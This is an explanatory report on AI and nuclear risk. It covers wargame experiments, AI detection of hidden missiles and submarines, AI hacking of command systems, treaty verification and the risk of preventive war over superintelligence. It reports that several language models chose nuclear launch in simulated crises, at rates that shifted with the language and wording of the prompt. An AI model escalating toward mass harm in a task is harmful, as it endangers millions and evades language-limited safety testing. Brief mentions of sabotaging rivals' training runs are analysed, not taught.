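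When Alpha was going to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 per cent of the time in English and never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, its launch rate fell from 93 per cent in English to 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha could win only by launching, the language made little difference to Sonnet, but the larger Claude Opus 4.6 launched 90 per cent of the time in English and 43 per cent in Japanese.

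Touchent also separated the language of the question from the language in which he told the model to reason. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Alpha was already winning:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up the moral cost or the millions of lives at stake, which the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and he could not examine the training data. Oddly, adding one sentence telling the model to think in English more than doubled its launch rate on the same English prompt, from 40 per cent with no instruction about how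 to reason.

Models were not reliably more cautious in languages other than English. When Alpha was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched 53 per cent of the time in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Developers who test a model's safety only in English could therefore miss dangerous behaviour in the languages that other governments use.

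GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of the large 2026 experiments. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the benchmark and was the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended games, but it launched in 93 to 100 per cent of Touchent's runs. Calling such a model cautious or aggressive makes little sense without specifying the task it was given.

### Simple ways to reduce escalation

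If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, other changes might make it more careful. Elbaum and Panter tested this using the design of Rivera's study and Mistral-7B, a small model with less safety training than most. They scored each action from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran ten simulations of each version.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
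|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to weigh its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it makes the model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often. At a lower temperature, such a model might recommend a nuclear strike every time in the few cases where that was already its most likely answer.

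Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked best. Nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten original simulations to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten simulations are not enough to show that. Payne's models escalated even though they also had to assess the situation and the risk of miscalculation before every move, so reflection may do much less when a model is trying to win.

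A lower score is not always better. An adviser that always recommended backing down would score well but might encourage an enemy to attack, and Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals. Still, adding 50 words to a prompt is easy, and an officer could try the prompt with and without them and compare the answers.

### Would real advice look like this?

None of these experiments shows what a model would recommend inside a real headquarters. Military systems have their own instructions, classified documents and software tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that any of these could change a model's behaviour. Multiple-choice questions also leave out options a good adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or waiting for better information.

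Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people do the same tasks as the models. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether recommending a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model, is high. Jensen and colleagues left out experts partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a large and varied group. League and Dawson point out that people behave differently in wargames too. They are more inclined to act than they would be in reality, because they came to play and nobody will die.

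The models are also out of date. The newest that Touchent tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1, and the leading developers have since released stronger ones. Newer models might be more careful, or they might be better at finding whatever strategy wins the game. A developer could repeat all these tests on a new model within days, which would be more useful than extrapolating from old ones. But passing would not prove that the model was safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no method can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

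The largest gap in the evidence is how people would act on a model's recommendations. A president might ignore a chatbot's suggestion to threaten nuclear war, but could come to see such a threat as normal if models included it in every list of options. Jensen and colleagues raise this concern, but their experiment had no human decision-makers, and they leave the effect of such advice on people for future research. For now, the evidence supports worrying about inconsistent advice that depends heavily on how someone asks for it, but it is much weaker evidence that language models have a general preference for nuclear war.

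### Simulations as a tool for planners

Some military planners want to use language models in wargames to learn about crises. A wargame with human experts takes a long time to organise, and few institutions can repeat one often enough to draw statistical conclusions. League and Dawson say that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours. With AI players, researchers can also change one factor at a time, such as the number of warheads. This is nearly impossible with people because they differ from each other and remember the last game.

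*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game the institute ran in November 2025. Defence attachés from NATO countries played against an AI system built to act as an enemy state with its own goals and limits. An opponent like this could give officers more practice at managing a crisis, which they can otherwise get only when enough experts are free to play the other side.

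Panda and Reddie object to wargames in which models replace all the human players. They argue that such games provide data about language models, while humans still make the real nuclear decisions. They would rather have models write scenarios, answer players' requests for information, suggest how an enemy might respond and search the notes after the game. League and Dawson agree that models can do these jobs. But they expect officials to rely on AI advice in future crises, and a realistic wargame would then have to include the AI. A government might also want to know what its rival's AI tools tend to recommend.

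Running more games does not remove a model's bias, because every copy of the model shares it. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was repeating history instead of responding to the situation, so a thousand such games would have made the invasion look certain.

Simulations can make a policy argument look better supported than it is. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, ran a tabletop exercise with people, trained a language model on the results, and built its own theory of escalation into the simulation. It then used the simulated wars to support its view that nuclear use in one region need not lead to an all-out exchange. That view may be right, but a model built from the exercise and the theory was likely to produce results that fit them.

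Planners have better grounds for using simulations to look for dangers they have overlooked. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, by Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, describes a prototype from RAND, an American research organisation, designed to flag strategies that are riskier than they seem, not to identify good ones. Language models could serve the same purpose. If a simulated war begins because one side mistakes the evacuation of an embassy for preparation to attack, planners can ask whether their own evacuation plans might be misread, even if the simulation can't show how likely that is.

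## Finding hidden missiles, attacking command systems and checking treaties

Concrete protects missiles in silos, but other nuclear weapons survive because the enemy can't find them. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide, and Britain relies entirely on submarines. Second-strike capability therefore depends heavily on hiding, which AI could make harder because it is good at finding things in large amounts of data.

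Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the non-profit 80,000 Hours that a state could take away a rival's ability to retaliate by destroying all the rival's weapons, blocking its launch orders, or shooting down the missiles that survived an attack. She and her co-author, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that AI will make this possible, unless it advances too fast for rivals to respond.

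### Missiles on trucks

Satellites are improving quickly, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). The American company Planet has 21 satellites that together photograph a given place about six times a day, showing details half a metre across, and it plans to reach 30 times a day. But cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have only about 30 per cent of the time over land. To follow a truck continuously, an attacker would need radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud.

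MacDonald's *Hide and Seek* (2021), an MIT doctoral thesis, estimated that this would take at least 50 radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. Small satellites offer only a modest saving so far. The Finnish company ICEYE's radar satellites cost $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in a system that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a small satellite surveys only about a hundredth of the area, so matching one large satellite would take about 100 small ones and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

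An attacker also has to hit the launcher before it drives away. Consider a launcher that averages 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. The attacker must cover everywhere the launcher could have gone since the last picture:

search area = π × (speed × time from picture to impact)²

The table assumes that one warhead destroys any launcher within four kilometres, and so covers about 50 square kilometres.

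| Time between pictures | Longest time from picture to impact | Distance driven | Search area | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4.5 hours | 180 km | 101,800 km² | 2,025 |
| 48 minutes | 78 minutes | 52 km | 8,500 km² | 169 |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 27 km | 2,230 km² | 44 |
| None (continuous tracking until launch) | 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 25 |

With six pictures a day, the search area for one truck is nearly the size of Iceland. These areas are overestimates, because launchers can't cross lakes or mountains. Destroying a launcher confined to a single road would take only about five warheads in the last case. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or leave them.

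Better satellites can't reduce the number of warheads needed per launcher below 25, because the launcher keeps moving while the missile is in the air. Destroying 100 launchers at that rate would take 2,500 warheads, more than the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy. An attacker could instead send the missile new directions in flight, but the United States has avoided this because it fears an enemy would interfere with the signal. Faster missiles would also help. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that a submarine's missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. That would cut the number to about three warheads per launcher, but only for launchers close enough to the sea.

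### Telling a launcher from a lorry

AI is most useful for examining satellite images, because there are far more of them than people can look at. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), machine learning already helps with much of the initial processing at the US agency that analyses these images. China parades its missile launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign developers good pictures for training their software.

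Launchers are hard to identify reliably because they are very rare among vehicles. If there are a million other vehicles for every launcher, software that mistakes 0.01 per cent of them for launchers will report 100 false targets for each real one. Software can also become much less accurate when conditions change. In 2021 the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a missile seen at a slant. When tested with several missiles seen almost from above, it was correct about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Newer software is much better at recognising images, but developers cannot train it on disguises that an enemy keeps secret until a war.

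In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry from the outside. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that hiding is becoming much harder because a launcher now has to fool cameras and radar at once, but a launcher built like a lorry could fool both. Others could hide under netting, in tunnels or among decoys.

Like satellites, phones and other devices can reveal where the crews are. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that these devices leave trails of data that AI can piece together. On New Year's Day 2023, a Ukrainian missile strike killed 89 Russian soldiers, and Russia's government said their phones had given away their position. A missile unit can leave its own phones behind, but it has less control over the phones and cameras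 of people it drives past.

Chinese experts have long worried about this. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) questioned whether a planned American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but concluded that their survival was still not guaranteed because the United States had so many warheads to fire at them.

### Listening for submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies detect submarines mainly by sound. Only low-pitched sound travels far, and it reaches microphones distorted and mixed with the noise of waves and ships. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide with each other.

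In open water, the intensity of sound falls roughly with the square of the distance. Software that can recognise a signal a quarter as strong therefore doubles the detection range. If engineers then cut the submarine's noise to a quarter, the range falls back to where it was. Machine learning can pick out faint patterns and combine weak signals from many microphones, but it can't recover a sound that noise has completely drowned out. Setting it to catch fainter signals also produces more false alarms. Stefanick thinks the range of passive listening is shrinking despite better software. Navies can send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes instead, but this reveals that they are searching.

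Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum and space-based sensors. He found that only AI-assisted listening would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

The alternatives, such as magnetic sensors, are limited by their short range. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive detects it only ten times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would extend the range from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres. American missile submarines can reach targets in Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean. An underwater drone that travels at 12 kilometres an hour and detects submarines within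 five kilometres covers 2,880 square kilometres a day. Searching the whole area once a day would take about 100,000 such drones, and a submarine moving at only five knots would travel more than 200 kilometres between searches.

An article from City St George's, a London university, is more optimistic about finding submarines, arguing that swarms of drones could share what they detect and that AI could learn to predict where submarines go. But even if predictions ruled out nine-tenths of the ocean, the search would still take 10,000 drones. Pimpale suggests using radar satellites to spot the wakes that submarines leave on the surface. But submarines can avoid this by staying deep and slow. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at five knots 100 metres down leaves no detectable wake.

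Russian and Chinese submarines operate closer to home because American attack submarines can detect them more easily and because they would have to pass American allies to reach the open ocean. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy. Russia and China now protect their submarines with ships, aircraft and mines in nearby seas. Stefanick expects new sensors to help the defender more than the attacker, because a navy can install and repair them more easily in its own waters.

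China is also building a network of sensors from the seabed to space. Graham and Singer consider it a challenge to American submarines in the western Pacific (*China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*). It matters most for attack submarines, which have to come close, while submarines carrying Trident missiles can stay thousands of kilometres away. Detection ranges may also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as ocean warming. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how warming affects the hunt for submarines.

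### How close to perfect a first strike must be

Pimpale's argument for worrying is mainly economic. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the attacker wins by building more missiles, but the defender wins if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, so the leading country could afford vast networks of satellites, drones and interceptors.

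Pimpale's own figures support a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects this because many aerospace parts cost far more than their materials, but robots or people would still have to build the parts. The country trying to hide its missiles can respond with nets, decoys and disguised trucks, which need no advanced AI. It can also use AI, for example to imitate the radio signals of real launchers.

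Even a very capable attacker would face bad odds. Against 100 launchers and ten submarines, with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the probability of destroying them all is:

0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

With a 95 per cent chance of success against each target, the chance of complete success is below half a per cent. The failures would not be independent, since one flaw in the software could hide every launcher of the same type. That makes complete success more likely than the formula suggests, but a failure much worse. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting, which would stop about 24 warheads.

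The attacker would also have to trust a plan that nobody had tested. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as certain. A cautious president would not, but a president who believed that China was about to attack anyway might accept much worse odds.

### Fear of losing the weapons

Fear of a first strike can cause harm even if such a strike is impossible. Governments can't inspect their rivals' best software, so they have to guess what it can find, and if they underestimate it, they could lose their deterrent. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI could push countries to use weapons they expect to lose.

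A frightened government can send its launchers and submarines out of their bases. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons during peacetime, which makes them easy targets. Moving them makes them safer, but a rival's analysts would see the empty garrisons in satellite images and might think the government was preparing to attack. The government can also authorise local commanders in advance to launch if they lose contact with the capital, or adopt launch on warning. Both policies make a mistaken launch more likely.

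These steps are tempting in a crisis because they are quick. A government with ten years to prepare has safer choices, such as quieter submarines and more decoys. Gradual progress in AI is therefore less dangerous than a sudden breakthrough or a rumour of one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that countries' beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk they will take in adding AI to their nuclear forces.

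China may be acting on this fear. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the American think tank CSIS, says China is on course to have 350 new missile silos by the 2030s and that its military writers still worry about whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack. But silos are a poor way to protect missiles from a first strike, and some experts think China wants prestige or superiority instead. The expansion also began before the recent advances in AI, so AI can't be its original cause.

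Russia's recent experience is more reassuring. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from civilian trucks parked near five Russian air bases and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but its submarines and land-based missiles were unharmed, so it had no reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate.

### Hacking command systems

Cutting communications could be easier than finding every missile. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered a hidden electronic route through which outsiders might have sent launch orders to its submarines. More recent reviews have found serious weaknesses in new weapons, including the next American missile submarine. Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces relied on. This disrupted their communications, but they still mounted an effective defence.

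A state might attack nuclear communications without meaning to. Nuclear and conventional forces sometimes share satellites, radars and networks, which analysts call *entanglement*. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack American early-warning satellites to weaken the missile defences of US forces in the region. Leaders in Washington could think China was blinding them before a nuclear strike. Hacking is also ambiguous, because an intruder who only wants to collect intelligence may need the same access as one who plans to shut the system down. If AI lets states break into many more networks, they are more likely to enter a nuclear one by accident.

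AI became much better at hacking in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Pimpale says the model showed that AI can find software flaws. He thinks attackers probably couldn't use such models to take over a warning system, but could use them to delay it or make officers doubt it. Doubt alone could be dangerous if officers had only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real.

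Better hacking skills are less useful against networks with no internet connection, because attackers can't exploit flaws in systems they can't reach. But staff must still install updates and replace parts, so isolation is never complete. The Stuxnet attack of 2010, for example, struck an Iranian nuclear site that was cut off from the internet. AI therefore adds most to the danger from attackers who already have a way in, such as a foreign intelligence service with access to a supplier. Old equipment also offers some protection. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, points out that long-range missiles can run on technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise.

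An attacker who did get in would have trouble knowing whether the plan would work. Winter-Levy notes that testing malicious software on the real network could look like the start of a war, while a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed. For these reasons, Fetter and Sankaran doubt that hacking would give a country much more reason to strike first, though a country that had already decided to attack might use it to limit the retaliation.

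Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws before an enemy does. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cyber defence of its nuclear command systems. Its engineers have a large advantage over foreign hackers because they have access to the real equipment and code. But repairs to nuclear systems need careful testing, so a flaw that AI finds in an hour could remain unfixed for months.

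### Counting weapons instead of targeting them

Satellite pictures that are a day old can't guide an attack on a moving missile truck, but they can still be good enough to check a treaty because they can show a new base or silo. Planet's smaller satellites photograph the whole Earth every day in enough detail to show objects about four metres across. In 2021 American researchers used commercial satellite pictures to find more than 100 missile silos under construction near the Chinese city of Yumen. Software could search a whole country for similar sites and leave people to check the most suspicious ones.

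Inspectors can also work with much weaker detection than an attacker needs. If a system has a 20 per cent chance of spotting a forbidden launcher each month, and each month's chance is independent, it has a 93 per cent chance of spotting it within a year. That may be enough to deter cheating. An attacker using the same system would miss about 80 of 100 launchers on the day of the strike. False alarms also matter less to inspectors, because they lead to an inspection or an awkward diplomatic question. Fetter and Sankaran expect better monitoring to make rivals' forces more predictable and so reduce the worst-case guesses that drive arms races.

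The same reasoning applies to *safeguards*, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. The agency keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium and installs seals and cameras in nuclear plants. AI can search months of recordings for the few minutes when someone moved a container. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so even a small unexplained loss matters.

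AI can't make up for inspectors losing access to nuclear sites. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and for months inspectors couldn't account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Satellites could photograph the damaged buildings and tunnel entrances but couldn't measure what was inside.

The Federation of American Scientists lists support for verification among the less risky uses of AI, but warns that governments may later use such tools for more dangerous purposes. A system built to count launchers could also help target them. One safeguard would be to share images only after a delay, which would hardly affect a yearly count but would give launchers time to move. States could also agree to show their weapons at set times. Under the 1991 START treaty, each side could ask the other to open the roofs of its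 launcher garages so that satellites could count the launchers inside.

### What nobody can check without New START

New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The two governments also exchanged data on where their weapons were and notified each other when they moved them. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so both governments had stopped receiving much of this information before the treaty expired.

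Satellites can still count silos, bombers and submarines in port, but they can't see how many warheads are inside a missile's nose. From above, 100 missiles that can each carry between one and six warheads look the same whether they hold 100 or 600 in total. AI could look for indirect signs, such as convoys travelling from a storage site to a missile base, but these wouldn't show whether the warheads were additions or replacements. Satellites also can't count warheads in storage, which New START never limited.

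Each side will therefore have to rely more on intelligence estimates, and cautious planners will tend to assume the high end of the range. Better software could narrow the estimates, but its results would be less convincing than an inspection. A government accused of cheating could dismiss the other side's analysis as a software error or a fabrication, whereas under New START both sides signed the inspectors' report.

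A new treaty might also need to cover the technology used to find weapons. Pimpale suggests limits on satellites, interceptors and the computing power that states use for military research, but he doubts the country in the lead would agree to them. Other countries could count the satellites from the ground, but they would find it much harder to check the computing limit, because a data centre used to design interceptors can look just like one serving ordinary customers.

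## War over the race to build advanced AI

AI could also cause a nuclear crisis without any military using it, if governments decide it is worth fighting over. Several leading developers expect to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. A government that expected a rival to build it first and gain lasting dominance might attack before that happened.

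### Why a state might attack early

A state starts a *preventive war* because it expects to be much weaker later. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a teaching page, distinguishes this from a pre-emptive attack, which exploits the advantage of striking first. Such a state would rather fight now on good terms, despite the losses, than accept a peaceful settlement on bad terms later.

Suppose a government values its present position at 50 points and life under a dominant rival at 5. It thinks the rival's AI project has a 60 per cent chance of producing dominance. Waiting is then worth:

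0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 23

The government could instead destroy the project. That would cost it 5 points in sanctions and reprisals, and would carry a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, which it values at −100. Attacking is worth:

0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × (−100) = 30.5

Attacking looks better than waiting, even though nuclear war is by far the worst outcome. If the chance of dominance were only 20 per cent, waiting would be worth 41 and the government would leave the project alone.

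A deal could leave both sides better off than an attack would. If the rival promised to leave the other state with 40 points after becoming dominant, waiting would be worth 44 points to that state. But once dominant, the rival would have no reason to keep the promise, and both governments know this in advance. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and James Fearon made it a standard explanation of war in a 1995 article.

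The table shows how likely dominance must seem before attacking looks better than waiting. In the last column, a failed attack subtracts the same 5 points and leaves the project running.

| Chance that attacking leads to nuclear war | Attack always stops the project | Attack stops it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 52% |
| 10% | 43% | 79% |
| 20% | 76% | Never |

The points are invented, but a RAND study of preventive attack lists similar considerations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025): the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. According to Clark, the study finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. He sees an awkward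 choice for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), an earlier version of the study, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. History gives some support to the first conclusion. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants before its first test but decided against it.

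### Would the winner really dominate?

Fearon himself doubts that AI would let one nuclear power dominate another. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI will not provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence, for much the same reasons that it is hard to destroy every hidden missile and submarine. Even a country with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

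The lead may also be short. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was then only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. But a six-month lead could matter much more if AI took over AI research and progress sped up.

Even if Fearon is right, a state might attack because it fears losing its deterrent, as Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same collection. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who was ahead.

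### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that governments could turn the temptation to attack a rival's AI project into a form of deterrence, which they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. In their view, no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival would either become dominant or create a machine that nobody controlled. Each would threaten to disable the other's project, so neither would try to build superintelligence alone.

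The threat would grow in steps. Governments would first spy on each other's AI developers. If they found a dangerous project, they could secretly sabotage it, for example by corrupting a *training run*, the long computation that produces a model. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies. The last step, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), would be wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

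Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur would not have to reveal itself, since the project would fail either way.

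Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would make the world more stable because states would no longer benefit from secretly racing for dominance. A government confident that it could stop a rival's project later would also have less reason to attack early. States that can sabotage each other would have a reason to accept inspections, which could reassure both sides that no attack was needed. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which projects would provoke them, agree on an order of steps for responding, and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

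The comparison with Iran is less encouraging for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) than its proponents suggest. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran in 2025 without risking nuclear retaliation from it, but an attack on China or the United States would carry that risk. Iran also responded by suspending cooperation with inspectors, so outsiders knew less about its nuclear material, whereas MAIM depends on sabotage leading to more openness.

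### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but AI research advances gradually, often inside ordinary companies. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human researchers involved. MIRI objects that once such systems are running, the remaining work might go too fast for a rival to notice and respond. An earlier line would be hard to define, because a model that is better at programming in general is also better at AI research. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it new tools or further training. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government would need those inspections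 to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which is enough time to interfere. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the U.S. power grid with a cyberattack.

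Their reply works better for the power grid than for AI. Everyone would notice if a large part of the American grid failed, but outsiders could not easily tell whether people still directed a laboratory's research. The line has also become harder to see since they wrote. Rendall and colleagues say AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and suggest that a cycle of AI improving AI may have begun. If human involvement shrinks gradually over several years, the start of fully automated research may never be obvious.

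### Can sabotage stop a project?

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the model. Physical sabotage may also do limited damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed the projects, but MIRI's author had not yet seen a game in which it stopped them.

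Developers could also spread a training run across many sites or move computers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that a developer who spent time and money hiding or protecting them would fall behind. They argue that delay is useful too, because it would make every advance more expensive for a reckless country and give others time to respond. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney suggests that a country could also slow a rival by claiming to have planted hidden code in the rival's models, so that its army no longer dares to use them.

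Whether the prospect of delay deters a government from racing depends on what it thinks is at stake. MIRI doubts that a government hoping for world dominance, or trying to avoid subjugation, would stop because of a few months' delay. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something worse than damage to its computers, and such a threat makes war more likely. MIRI would prefer governments to set limits much earlier, on making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily, though such limits would delay some of AI's benefits.

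Experts therefore give opposite advice about protecting data centres. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating sites, so that an attack would achieve less. In the invented example, if the risk of nuclear war were 10 per cent, this would raise the chance of dominance needed to justify an attack from 43 to 79 per cent. Supporters of MAIM want to keep data centres vulnerable, because they fear that a rival would see hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before the work was finished. RAND's advice seems safer if a country can protect its sites before anyone is close to superintelligence, but starting during a crisis would be much riskier.

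Better cyber defences could have a similar drawback. An earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that a system of mutual threats is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

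### From a data centre to a nuclear war

A limited attack could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous than trying to stop it. A president would find a missile strike on an American data centre even harder to ignore. The targeted computers might also serve hospitals, banks or the armed forces, so an attack could do far more damage than its planners intended.

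Delaney's list of possible attacks ends with nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and a nuclear detonation high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse from such a detonation could damage electronics and power grids across the country. He considers the more extreme attacks much less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. Without an agreed sequence of steps, they argue, frightened governments would attack earlier and with worse information. A sequence that begins with minor sabotage would at least let each side show how serious it was. This is a fair defence of discussing limits in advance but a weaker defence of sabotage, because the victim of a cyberattack may not know whether it is a warning or the start of a larger attack.

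Delaney has tried to put numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25 per cent

This is his estimate of the chance that MAIM would work roughly as described. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance, about two-thirds as high, that China would attack and the United States would not back down. A major war seems most likely in that case. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a forceful response.

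### RAND's six paths to war

Four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, considered a wider range of dangers in a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They described six ways in which AI could contribute to a major war:

- a state gains a large advantage and uses it for aggression
- a state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage
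- AI makes war cheaper in lives and money, so leaders are readier to start one
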